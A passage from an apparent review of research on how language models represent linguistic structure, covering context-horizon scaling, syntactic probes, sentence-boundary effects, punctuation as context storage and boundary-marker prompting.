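For TinyStories, β is 0.88, so ten times the data lengthens the horizon by a factor of 10^(1/1.76), or about 3.7. Making the horizon ten times longer takes nearly 60 times the data.

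The next step is to work out how much a longer horizon helps. A model that can use only n* tokens of context can't have an average surprisal below the conditional entropy H_n at n = n*. The excess of this entropy over its long-run level falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for n gives

excess loss ∝ (P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

This holds only if models quickly learn to make good use of the tokens within the horizon. If they learned slowly, that would limit the loss instead. Cagnetta and colleagues found that, on TinyStories with contexts of up to 12 tokens, the part of the loss due to poor use of the available context fell faster than the formula's overall rate, as required.

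### Predictions for natural text

The measured values of β and γ give loss exponents of 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText. Ten times the data should therefore cut the excess loss by about 35% on TinyStories and 28% on WikiText. To test this, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on samples of increasing size and recorded the lowest loss at each size.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
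|---|---|---|
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, five smallest samples (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all samples fitted (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good for a formula with no adjustable constants, especially on small samples. In TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger samples. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail as the horizon approaches the longest context a model can take. The WikiText test is less demanding because the uncertainty in β widens the predicted range.

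Cagnetta and colleagues also tested the horizon more directly by plotting the loss separately for each context length n. When they divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the curves for different lengths nearly coincided, as the theory predicts. The exception was LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best when β was between 0.6 and 0.7, below the measured range. A β of 0.65 would imply a loss exponent of 0.25, but the loss of these models still fell at a rate compatible with 0.185. They do not explain the discrepancy.

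An earlier test by Cagnetta and Wyart, on single characters from Shakespeare and Wikipedia, had similar results. In Shakespeare, correlations fell with distance as a power law with an exponent of about 1.4. The amount of data at which a model had learned all it could from its context grew as about the 2.8 power of the context's length, twice that exponent. The horizon may not be a strict limit for every network. On artificial grammars, convolutional networks can do better than pairwise correlations would suggest, because they apply what they learn at one position to all the others.

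These results support the idea that more data lets a model use more distant text, but they are not evidence that it builds levels. The derivation uses only the two power laws, and flat segments of very uneven length can also make correlations decay as a power law. Correlations in natural text also lack the steps that would reveal separate levels. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the steps in their artificial data to its fixed tree, unambiguous rules and equal probabilities, none of which real text has.

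The tests on natural text also don't reach paragraph length, because even the largest samples gave a horizon of only a few tens of tokens. If β stayed at 0.88, extending the horizon from 30 tokens to 300 would take nearly 60 times as much data, which is easily feasible for models trained on trillions of tokens. But WikiText's correlations bend near lag 32, so the exponent measured within a few sentences may not hold across paragraphs.

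## Do models represent phrases and clauses within a sentence?

A linear probe can rebuild most of an English sentence's grammatical tree from a language model's hidden states, which is good evidence that those states carry information about grammar. The evidence is weaker that they hold phrases and clauses as distinct units, or that models use grammatical information to predict words. The results also depend on how annotators draw the tree.

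### A map from hidden states to trees

Most of this research uses dependency trees, which link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. Every word except one depends on another word, called its head. In "The dog near the gate barked", "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject, and "gate" depends on "dog" because it helps identify the dog. "Near" and the second "the" depend on "gate", and the first "the" depends on "dog". In the tree, "barked" is one link from "dog", which comes four words earlier, and two links from "gate", the word just before it.

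Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states reflect distances in the tree. Their structural probe is a matrix B that transforms every hidden state h into a new vector Bh. The predicted distance between words i and j is

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The method has four steps:

1. In each annotated sentence, count the edges between every pair of words.
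2. Adjust B until the predicted distances are as close as possible to these counts. The language model itself does not change.
3. In a new sentence, compute all the distances and join the words into the tree with the smallest total distance.
4. Score the percentage of the annotated edges that appear in this tree.

Squared distance suits the task because it can match any tree exactly if each edge has its own perpendicular direction. Suppose B places "barked" at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "gate" at (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 between "dog" and "barked", 1 between "gate" and "dog", and 1² + 1² = 2 between "gate" and "barked". Each of the other three words needs one more dimension. If the probe linked "gate" to "barked" instead of to "dog", it would still recover four of the five edges and score 80%.

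Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on *Wall Street Journal* sentences:

| Source of the tree | Edges recovered |
|---|---|
| No probe, each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7% |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained network | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
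| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

A second probe used the squared length of Bh to predict a word's depth, which is the number of edges between the word and the top of the tree. With BERT-large, it found the top word in 89.4% of sentences, compared with 64.4% with the untrained network. Recovering edges needed only a small part of the hidden state, since accuracy stopped rising once Bh had 64 to 128 dimensions, while the hidden states had 768 or 1,024.

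### Direction shows the kind of link

The structural probe's distances are the same for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat", because both nouns are one edge from the verb in each sentence. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed that the direction from one word to another shows how they are related. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's objective and adds a second one, based on the difference between the transformed vectors of each pair of linked words. This objective pushes the differences to be parallel for links of the same kind, such as subject and verb, and perpendicular for links of different kinds. To classify a new link, the probe finds the kind whose average direction matches best. Whether the link points along that direction or against it shows which word is the head.

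To test this, Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two links of the same kind were more similar in direction than two links of different kinds. This was the case 95% of the time for the polar probe and 74% for the structural probe. A polar probe on an untrained network scored 50%, which is chance. Hidden states without a probe scored 80%, probably because words of the same part of speech have similar vectors, so part of the polar probe's success may come from recognising nouns and verbs. The polar probe got the link, its direction and its kind all correct for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. It was no better than the structural probe at finding which words are linked.

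Diego-Simón and colleagues also compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". "Book" and "fascinates" are next to each other in the first sentence and eight words apart in the second. In plots of the probe's output, the words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement for both sentences. The arrangement would have changed if it depended only on the number of words between "book" and "fascinates".

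### What else could produce a tree?

A probe trained on thousands of annotated sentences might learn to parse sentences itself instead of reading a parse that the model has already made. Control tasks measure this risk for part-of-speech tags. For trees, the best check is to give the same probe poorer input. The probe recovered only 26.8% of edges from word vectors without context, so it cannot build trees from the words alone. The gap of 17 to 23 points between the untrained network and the trained models must come from what the models learned. The structural probe therefore meets test 1 for grammatical links, because it reads them better from trained hidden states than simple cues would allow. *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids the risk by extracting trees from a model's attention scores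 without training a probe network.

Word order and word identity still explain much of the score. The untrained network passes on little else, yet it scores nearly three-quarters as high as BERT-large. A probe can also use meaning, for example to guess that "dog" goes with "barked" without any grammar. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) removes much of this help by using grammatical but nonsensical sentences. With one probe, GPT-2 fell behind a simple baseline, while BERT kept a lead of up to 20.4 points. BERT's hidden states therefore contain more than associations between words, but a probe gets less of the tree from grammar than its score on ordinary sentences suggests.

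The annotation scheme also affects the result. The tree described above follows Universal Dependencies, a widely used standard. Hewitt and Manning used an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, in which "gate" depends on "near" and "near" depends on "dog". This puts "gate" three edges from "barked" instead of two. Linking each word to the next would recover three of the five edges under Stanford Dependencies and two under Universal Dependencies.

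Both schemes represent phrases only indirectly. The noun phrase "The dog near the gate" consists of "dog" and everything that depends on it, directly or through other words. A probe could recover these links even if nothing in the hidden states marked the phrase as a unit. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues) comes closer to phrases by tracking groups of links through BERT's layers. Small structures such as subject noun phrases emerged in lower layers than the links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. A model that built sentences from phrases would show this order, but it could also arise if short links were easier to compute than long ones.

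### Clause differences that the annotation omits

If a probe trained on Universal Dependencies trees detects a difference that the trees do not contain, the difference must come from the hidden states. Chen and Chin (2026) looked for such a difference in 1,000 sets of three questions in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They measured the probe distance between the subject and verb of the embedded clause, such as "him" and "eat", in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

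| Question | Embedded clause | Edges apart | Words apart | Probe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | Bare verb | 1 | 1 | Baseline |
| What did she expect him to eat? | Infinitive with "to" | 1 | 2 | Longer |
| What did she think he ate? | Finite (has tense) | 1 | 1 | Shorter |

This pattern appeared at most layers in all 13 models. The distances typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3, from a baseline of about 2 to 3. The extra word "to" could explain the longer distance in the infinitive, but not the shorter one in the finite clause, where the two words are adjacent, as they are in the baseline.

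Chen and Chin offer phases as one possible explanation of the pattern. In Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, a theory of grammar, a phase is a part of a sentence that the grammar completes as a unit, after which most of its contents are closed to further operations. On their analysis, the infinitive has a phase boundary between its subject and its verb, which increases the distance between them. The finite clause has the same boundary, but the whole clause is also a phase, and being in the same phase reduces the distance. The bare clause has neither the boundary nor the shared phase. To predict a shorter distance in the finite clause, Chen and Chin have to assume that the shared phase has a stronger effect than the boundary, which doesn't follow from phase theory.

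The difference in meaning between "think" and "expect" could also affect the distance, so Chen and Chin compared two questions with "expect": "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?" The infinitive still had the longer distance in every model, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39. However, the pronouns in these questions also differ. "He" is nearly always the subject of a nearby verb, while "him" is usually the object of the verb before it, so a probe might place "he" closer to "ate" for that reason alone.

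Activation patching addresses this problem because it leaves the words unchanged. Chen and Chin replaced the hidden state of "expect" in the infinitive question with that of a verb such as "think", which introduces a finite clause. They predicted that "him" and "eat" would move closer together, that "what" and "him" would move apart, and that the reverse swap would have the opposite effects. All four changes went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. If the directions were independent coin flips, this would happen in only one model in 16. Swapping verbs that introduce the same kind of clause had no consistent effect. In one model, Qwen3-4B, "him" and "eat" moved apart when they were predicted to move closer, and Chen and Chin suggest that the model's original pattern may reflect surface features more than phases.

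This is fairly strong evidence that many models carry information about a clause's type from the verb that introduces the clause to the words inside it. It is weaker evidence for phases, because a model that recorded only "a finite clause follows" might behave the same way. The results partly meet test 3, since the distance differs between clauses with the same number of words between subject and verb. They do not meet test 4, because Chen and Chin measured how the patch changed other hidden states, not which words the models predicted. They also do not meet test 2, which requires separate signals for clauses and phrases.

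### Separating grammar from meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, isolated grammar by averaging instead of training a probe on trees. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words. For each sentence they computed two average vectors, called centroids:

- **Syntactic centroid:** the average for other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "We can barely see the stars".
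- **Semantic centroid:** the average for translations of the sentence into six languages.

They then removed the part of the sentence's vector that lies along one of the centroids, using the same formula as amnesic probing. To see what was lost, they trained a linear classifier to predict the sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and checked whether the sentence's English paraphrase was among the three paraphrases closest to it. The table gives the best result at any layer.

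| Removed from the sentence's vector | Part-of-speech sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Its syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| A randomly chosen syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |
| Its semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| A randomly chosen semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |

Each removal damaged the corresponding task and left the other intact, so the two kinds of information are at least partly separate. Acevedo and colleagues found a less complete separation when they tested whether sentences with similar vectors also have paraphrases with similar vectors. Removing the syntactic centroids weakened this match, especially in the middle layers, but removing the semantic centroids had little effect on the equivalent match between sentences with the same parts of speech. Sentences with the same parts of speech matched at every depth, whereas paraphrases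 matched poorly in the early layers and well in the middle ones.

However, Acevedo and colleagues point out that one sequence of parts of speech can fit two phrase structures. For example, "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She knew the man with a beard" share a sequence, but "with a knife" modifies "cut" and "with a beard" modifies "the man". When they checked a sample of their sequences by hand, most had only one structure in practice. Even so, a model that stored a flat list of parts of speech, with no phrases, could produce the results in the table. Comparing sentences that share a sequence but differ in structure, like the two above, would test for phrases more directly.

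### Does the tree affect what a model writes?

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) removed tree information and measured the effect on a model's answers, although the trees were diagrams, not sentences. Each prompt showed a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two or three of them. The best model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 88.5% of these problems. The researchers took the hidden states at the node numbers in its answers, reduced them to ten dimensions, and searched those dimensions for a subspace of up to five dimensions in which distance matched the number of edges between nodes, and for a direction that matched a node's depth.

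The distance probe, trained on trees with one or two levels below the root, also worked on trees with three or four. The depth probe transferred poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3. When Dawes and colleagues deleted the six dimensions for distance and depth while the model was answering, accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the six directions along which hidden states varied most during its reasoning. This suggests the model relied on a compact record of the tree. Deleting the six main directions of variation at the node numbers lowered accuracy even more, so the model also used information that the probes did not capture.

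The structure was weaker in the model's reasoning about school mathematics problems. Dawes and colleagues asked another language model to judge which steps depended on which, then probed for distance and depth in the resulting graph. The correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth, so the distance probe accounted for about 8% of the variation. On problems the model had originally solved, deleting the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.49 percentage points, compared with 2.75 for a random subspace of the same size. In a chat model the losses were 33.77 and 6.23 points, but random deletions also damaged that model more. In a separate test of finding the common ancestor of two nodes, deletion made about half of the correct answers wrong but corrected enough wrong ones to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

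These experiments show that a model can depend on a tree represented in a few dimensions, which makes it more plausible that models depend on grammatical trees in a similar way. They do not meet test 4 for phrases or clauses, because the model had to work out the tree from an explicit diagram and its task was to navigate that tree.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that how well probes could read a model's syntactic trees didn't significantly predict how good the model was at grammar overall. One might expect a relationship if models used these trees. The study measured grammatical skill with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, in which one sentence is acceptable and the other isn't, as in "The dog near the gates barks" and "The dog near the gates bark". A model succeeds if it gives the acceptable sentence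 the higher probability. Two of the three kinds of syntactic probe significantly predicted success on one type of grammar, the agreement of words such as "himself" with the noun they refer to. But a control probe trained on word meaning also predicted success on one of the grammatical tasks, so an isolated correlation of this kind is weak evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined individual pairs in four of the harder sets. In the example, the important link is between "dog" and "barks". The probe's success at finding such a link matched the model's success at choosing the right sentence only 40% to 60% of the time. If either the probe or the model succeeds about half the time, their results would match in about half the cases even if they were unrelated. This is a serious objection to treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of grammatical skill. It is less damaging to the idea that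 models use trees, because the probe can miss a link that the model represents in another form. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explanation of the method, Hewitt acknowledges that a probe can show only whether information is present in a form the probe can extract. The models' overall scores also differed so little that a correlation was unlikely to appear.

Behaviour can show that a model represents phrases, even without a probe. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, gave people and language models a single demonstration and asked them to infer which words to delete from a sentence. Both tended to delete a constituent, a group of words that forms a unit in the grammatical tree. In "The dog near the gate barked", "near the gate" is a constituent and "gate barked" is not. A simple model that used only the properties and positions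 of words did not show this preference. The deletions were consistent enough for the researchers to use them to reconstruct a tree for each sentence. The published version had 372 human participants, who spoke Chinese, English or both, according to the abstract in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*.

The deletion task tests phrases more directly than dependency probes do, and its evidence comes from the models' own output. But deleting a whole phrase often leaves a grammatical sentence, so a preference for fluent sentences could explain some of the pattern. The task also does not show where in the hidden states a model keeps the phrase, or whether it keeps a lasting record at all instead of working out the grouping when the instructions require it.

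## Do models treat a sentence boundary as a limit on context?

Language models give less weight to words before a sentence boundary than to equally distant words in the same sentence, but they still use the earlier words. In some experiments this reduction depends almost entirely on punctuation, while in others it appears in text with no punctuation.

### Swapping one word

A transformer can, in principle, use all earlier tokens equally. To find out how much a trained one uses them, Skrill and Norman-Haignere estimated an integration window for each unit, meaning each number in a layer's hidden state:

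1. Run a 600-word sequence through the model and record the unit's value at every position.
2. Replace one word with one of the five most probable alternatives, according to a separate model, and run the sequence again.
3. At each position from the swapped word onwards, take the absolute difference between the two values.
4. Average these differences over many swaps for each distance Δ, and divide by the average at the swapped word itself.

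The result starts at 1 and falls with distance. A mix of a power law and an exponential fitted it best:

window(Δ) ≈ c(Δ + 1)^(−a) + (1 − c)e^(−bΔ)

In the smallest version of GPT-2, the median share of the power law, c, rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11. Both parts also decayed more slowly in later layers. The median of a fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12, and the median of b fell from 4.386 in layer 2 to 0.697 in layer 6.

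The power law matters more than its share of about a quarter suggests. Suppose c is 0.27, a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, which are close to the later values. At the swapped word, the exponential part contributes 0.73 and the power law 0.27. Ten words later, the exponential part is below 0.001, but the power law is still 0.08. After a hundred words, the power law is 0.03. Over the whole window in GPT-2's last layer, the power-law part's total was 20 times the exponential part's.

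In an untrained GPT-2, the effect of swapping a word was the same at every distance beyond the swapped word itself, so the decay with distance comes from training. But averaging the effect at each distance can hide any change at sentence boundaries, as it does for correlations between words.

### A drop between sentences

To test whether sentence boundaries matter, Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five randomly chosen 12-word sentences into 60-word sequences. They removed punctuation and capitals. They used only single-token words, because words at the ends of sentences otherwise had slightly more tokens on average. They also made sure that swapping a word changed its initial vector by the same average amount at every position.

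They then compared swaps at neighbouring positions, measuring each effect at the same distance from the swapped word. In "erupted on monday ash covered the roofs", swapping "ash" and measuring the change at "the", two words later, stays within a sentence. Swapping "monday" and measuring at "covered", also two words later, crosses the boundary. If only distance mattered, swaps at neighbouring positions would have equal effects on average. In GPT-2 they did, except at sentence boundaries in later layers, where words before the boundary had less influence. The median size of this drop rose from 0.003 in layer 1 to 0.074 in layer 12. It rose similarly in LLaMA and in RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, but stayed near zero in the untrained GPT-2.

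The drop was about the same for sentences of 8 and 36 words, so it depends on the boundary rather than on a fixed number of tokens, as test 3 requires. The experiment also removed the most obvious surface cues, but it did not include the text-only predictor that test 1 requires.

Neighbouring sentences in these sequences were unrelated, so a model that simply gave less weight to unrelated words would show a drop without detecting any boundary. The drop also appeared in passages from real paragraphs, though it was somewhat smaller. But even in real paragraphs, words are more closely related to others in the same sentence, at least grammatically, so relatedness could still explain the drop.

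The results do not meet test 2, because different units produced similar effects. Sequences of six-word noun phrases gave a similar increase across layers. In texts that ChatGPT-4 wrote with three paragraphs of three sentences each, the drop was no larger at paragraph breaks than at other sentence boundaries. Skrill and Norman-Haignere note that the topic did not always change between these paragraphs, so a paragraph effect may exist in other texts.

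### Predicting from the last few words

A change in a hidden state may never affect the model's output. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, therefore measured predictions instead. They gave a model 100 words of an article and recorded its token distribution for the next word. Then they kept only the last few words intact, as a local window, and either removed the earlier words, shuffled them or replaced them with random ones. The local-prediction deficit is the difference between the two distributions, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M, this is

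JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The deficit is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no tokens in common. Suppose that after "Ash covered the", a model with the full context gives "roofs" a probability of 3/4 and "fields" 1/4, and a model with only the window reverses these probabilities. M is then 1/2 for each word, and the deficit is 0.19 bits.

Liu and Ding tested GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B on English and Chinese articles, varying the window length and the distance from the predicted word to the start of its sentence from 1 to 20 words each. As the window grew, the deficit fell roughly as a power law, dropped sharply where the window crossed the start of the sentence, and then levelled off. To isolate the drop, they fitted a smooth power-law surface to the deficits and compared the residuals on either side of the boundary. GPT-2 with random weights showed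 no boundary effect. The effect changed little with contexts of 1,000 words or in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

The levelling off suggests that a few words from the previous sentence add little to a prediction once the model has the whole current sentence. But part of the drop may occur because a longer window shows the model where the sentence starts. If random words come directly before "lava had reached the", there is no full stop to mark where the damaged text ends. This would explain why shuffled and random words produced stronger boundary effects than removing the earlier text.

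A hundred people did a similar task in Chinese, continuing articles from a point ten words into a sentence. They showed a weaker boundary effect than the models, and their deficit dropped at a window of nine words, just before the boundary. Liu and Ding suggest that people can infer from the words alone where a sentence starts. The human results are rough because each article and window length had only ten answers on average when the earlier words were random.

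### Is punctuation necessary?

When Liu and Ding deleted the last punctuation mark from the input, the models' boundary effect nearly disappeared. When they made the sentences meaningless by replacing nouns and verbs with others of the same part of speech, the effect only weakened. They conclude that punctuation, rather than grammar or meaning, mainly determines how much earlier context the models use.

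Commas had a less consistent effect. Before a conjunction such as "and" or "but", they produced a boundary effect in Chinese for both models. In English the effect was weak in Qwen2.5 and absent in GPT-2. Liu and Ding attribute this difference to the fact that a complete sentence typically follows a comma in Chinese, while a dependent clause often does in English. If so, the models respond to what a mark usually signals in each language rather than to the punctuation itself. Without the comma, only Qwen2.5 in Chinese still showed some effect.

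These results seem to contradict the drop that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found without any punctuation. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Skrill and Norman-Haignere | Liu and Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | One word swapped | Everything before the window removed or scrambled |
| Measure | Hidden states in each layer | Distribution for the next word |
| Models | GPT-2, LLaMA, RoBERTa | GPT-2, Qwen2.5 |
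| Text | Mainly unrelated sentences joined together | Articles |
| Punctuation removed | All | Last mark only |
| Boundary effect without it | Clear in later layers | Almost none |

The choice of model is unlikely to be the main reason, because both studies used GPT-2. The text matters more, because joining unrelated sentences creates a change of subject at every boundary, which is a strong cue even without a full stop.

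By removing punctuation, Liu and Ding may have given the models a misleading cue as well as taking away a helpful one. When other sentences in an article end with a full stop, a missing one is evidence that the sentence continues, which it wouldn't be in text without any punctuation.

The measures also differ in what they can detect. Liu and Ding compared neighbouring window lengths, so they could miss a boundary that a model infers gradually from several words. Skrill and Norman-Haignere combined effects from many positions, but they did not show that these effects reach the output. He and colleagues found hidden-state changes at sentence endings, but their texts kept the full stops, so they could not tell how much the changes depend on punctuation.

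Both results would make sense if models infer sentence boundaries from words as well as punctuation, but give punctuation more weight when the two conflict. Applying both measures to the same articles, with all punctuation removed, would test this.

### How earlier sentences keep their influence

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) presents a transformer in which sentence boundaries limit context. The model predicts the tokens of one sentence at a time. It can use earlier sentences only through stored representations of them, and it attends directly to only a fixed number of the most recent representations.

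Sentence boundaries don't limit the context an ordinary transformer can use, and the influence of earlier sentences fades gradually. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) estimated the influence of each earlier sentence in transcripts of TED talks and in fiction. Recent sentences had the most influence. In the talks, sentences at the same distance had the same influence wherever they appeared in the document. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence than others at the same distance, perhaps because they introduce people or things that return later.

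Researchers can observe the discount more directly in Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running memory from token to token. At every token, Mamba computes a number called the timestep from its input, then multiplies each part of its memory by a retention rate raised to the power of the timestep. With a retention rate of 0.5, a timestep of 0.1 keeps 93% of the old memory and a timestep of 3 keeps 12.5%. A larger timestep also gives the new token more weight.

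In *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026) found that Mamba's timesteps tended to be larger at the start of a sentence and smaller later in it. In most layers they were also larger where a big phrase or clause began or ended. Larger timesteps mean more forgetting, so Mamba tends to forget more at boundaries, by an amount that varies with the size of the grammatical break. This looks more like one graded scale than a separate signal for sentences. Yamamoto and colleagues did not check whether capitals and punctuation could explain these correlations, so the correlations do not meet test 1.

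### What does a full stop store?

A full stop's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence, so later tokens could attend to it instead of to the individual words. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about the earlier text a single token's hidden states contain. They combined one token's states from all layers into a single vector, then trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. Across several model families, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners, such as "the", and worst from nouns.

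This shows that these tokens carry a lot of context, but not that the model uses them as a summary. The trained copy is also a very powerful probe, which can fill gaps with its own knowledge of language. The word "the" scored as well as punctuation, although it usually comes mid-sentence, so carrying context is not specific to boundaries.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed different kinds of words and punctuation marks from the input of four models. The table gives the drop in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts scattered through a long text.

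| Removed from the input | MMLU | BABILong, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 points | 2.9 to 5.1 points |
| Common function words | 3.0 to 6.5 points | 4.0 to 8.6 points |

The larger loss from removing punctuation in long texts fits the idea that punctuation helps models keep track of context. But it is weak evidence about storage, because removing punctuation also makes text harder to parse and less like the models' training text. Removing function words takes away meaning as well.

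A better test is to change the hidden state at a full stop without changing the text. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, using three models fine-tuned to answer true, false or unknown to questions about short lists of facts and rules. In one experiment, they set the hidden states of full stops and question marks to zero in one layer to see whether the model needed them. They also set all the other states to zero to see whether punctuation was enough. In another experiment, they replaced the state of the first full stop with one from a different text. For example, they replaced the state at the end of "Dave is nice." with the one at the end of "Ben is purple.", then asked whether Ben is purple.

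| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient | Answers that followed the replaced full stop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 of 12 | Most at layer 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion parameters | 1 of 24 | About 20%, rising to 60% at layer 4, then 20% again |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | None | Little effect in any layer |

The replacement experiment is the stronger evidence. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, replacing the full stop's state had the most effect at about the layer where replacing the words of the sentence stopped working well. This suggests that information moves from the words to the full stop in the early layers. The effect may fall in later layers because other tokens have already copied the information. For these two models, the result partly meets test 4, because changing a boundary token's state changed the answer as predicted. But the state held the content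 of a sentence, which is different from a signal that a sentence has ended.

The zeroing results are harder to interpret. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark's state alone was enough for a correct answer. But the question mark ends the prompt, where a model would be expected to have its answer ready regardless of what punctuation does elsewhere. In the first five layers, full stops were necessary but not sufficient. The layer 4 results are especially odd, because GPT-2 did well when only the question mark's state remained but badly when only the full stops' states were removed, which leaves more information. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Alternatively, unnatural patterns of zeros may disrupt the model unpredictably.

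They suggest that Gemma relies less on punctuation either because it has a longer context window (the longest text a model can take) or because it learned from another model's outputs. The first explanation doesn't fit their figures, which give DeepSeek a window of 16,000 tokens and Gemma 8,000. The three models differ in size, design and training, so the cause remains unclear.

A single hidden state could hold quite a detailed summary. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated networks' internal vectors as sums of parts, each combining a vector for a word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. They could edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". If the vector at a full stop had this structure, it could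 record who did what as well as which words occurred.

Some directions in a model's hidden states seem to respond to boundaries themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several features with labels such as "sentence boundaries". According to the labels, one responds to full stops, paragraph breaks and bullet points alike, so it does not separate levels as test 2 requires. Another also responds to digits after a decimal point, which suggests it partly detects the "." character rather than the end of a sentence.

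### Adding extra boundary markers

If boundary tokens help models organise context, clearer ones might improve their answers. In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) inserted a special marker after every sentence in a prompt, including the worked examples, so that the model would also use the marker in its answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on reading comprehension (DROP), school mathematics (GSM8k), harder mathematics (MATH) and MMLU.

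| Model | DROP | GSM8k | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | +12.5 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Llama3-8B | +6.8 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +1.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +4.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

Markers helped most at sentence boundaries. The same number in random places gave only a small gain. Markers at fixed intervals worked best when they were 32 to 64 tokens apart, near the typical sentence length. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that inserting function words and punctuation at grammatical boundaries worked better than spacing the same number evenly.

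The prompts already marked sentence boundaries with ordinary punctuation, so the gains came from making those boundaries more distinctive. A tag used only to mark boundaries worked more reliably than an extra full stop or line break, perhaps because full stops and line breaks also have other functions. The last token of each sentence also attended more to the tag than to ordinary punctuation.

Extra tokens also give a model more computation before it answers, which may account for some of the benefit. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on text with sentence markers, and the model scored higher on all seven of their tests than it did with ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with ten pause tokens, unrelated to sentence boundaries, produced better results than sentence markers on GSM8k, MATH and DROP. Sentence markers were better on MMLU and two other tests of knowledge.

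The fine-tuned model still depended on the markers in its input. Without them, its accuracy on GSM8k fell from 74.9% to 71.4%, slightly below the 72.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned to use explicit markers but did not get the same benefit from the full stops already in the text.

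## Do models encode how sentences are connected?

Language models combine discourse markers such as "so" and "yet" with the meaning of the clauses around them, and interventions can locate some of the components involved. There is much weaker evidence that models encode relations that have no marker, and hardly any that they represent a whole text as a tree of relations.

### Two ways to annotate relations

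A discourse relation is the link between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. Most of the labels for testing models come from two annotation schemes. In one, Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), annotators start from EDUs and join neighbouring spans step by step into the document-wide trees that help to predict surprisal. At each join, they name the relation and decide whether one span is the nucleus, which has the main information, and the other a satellite, which supports it. In sentence 1.2 of the volcano passage, "Ash covered the roofs" is the nucleus and "because the wind blew from the north" is the satellite.

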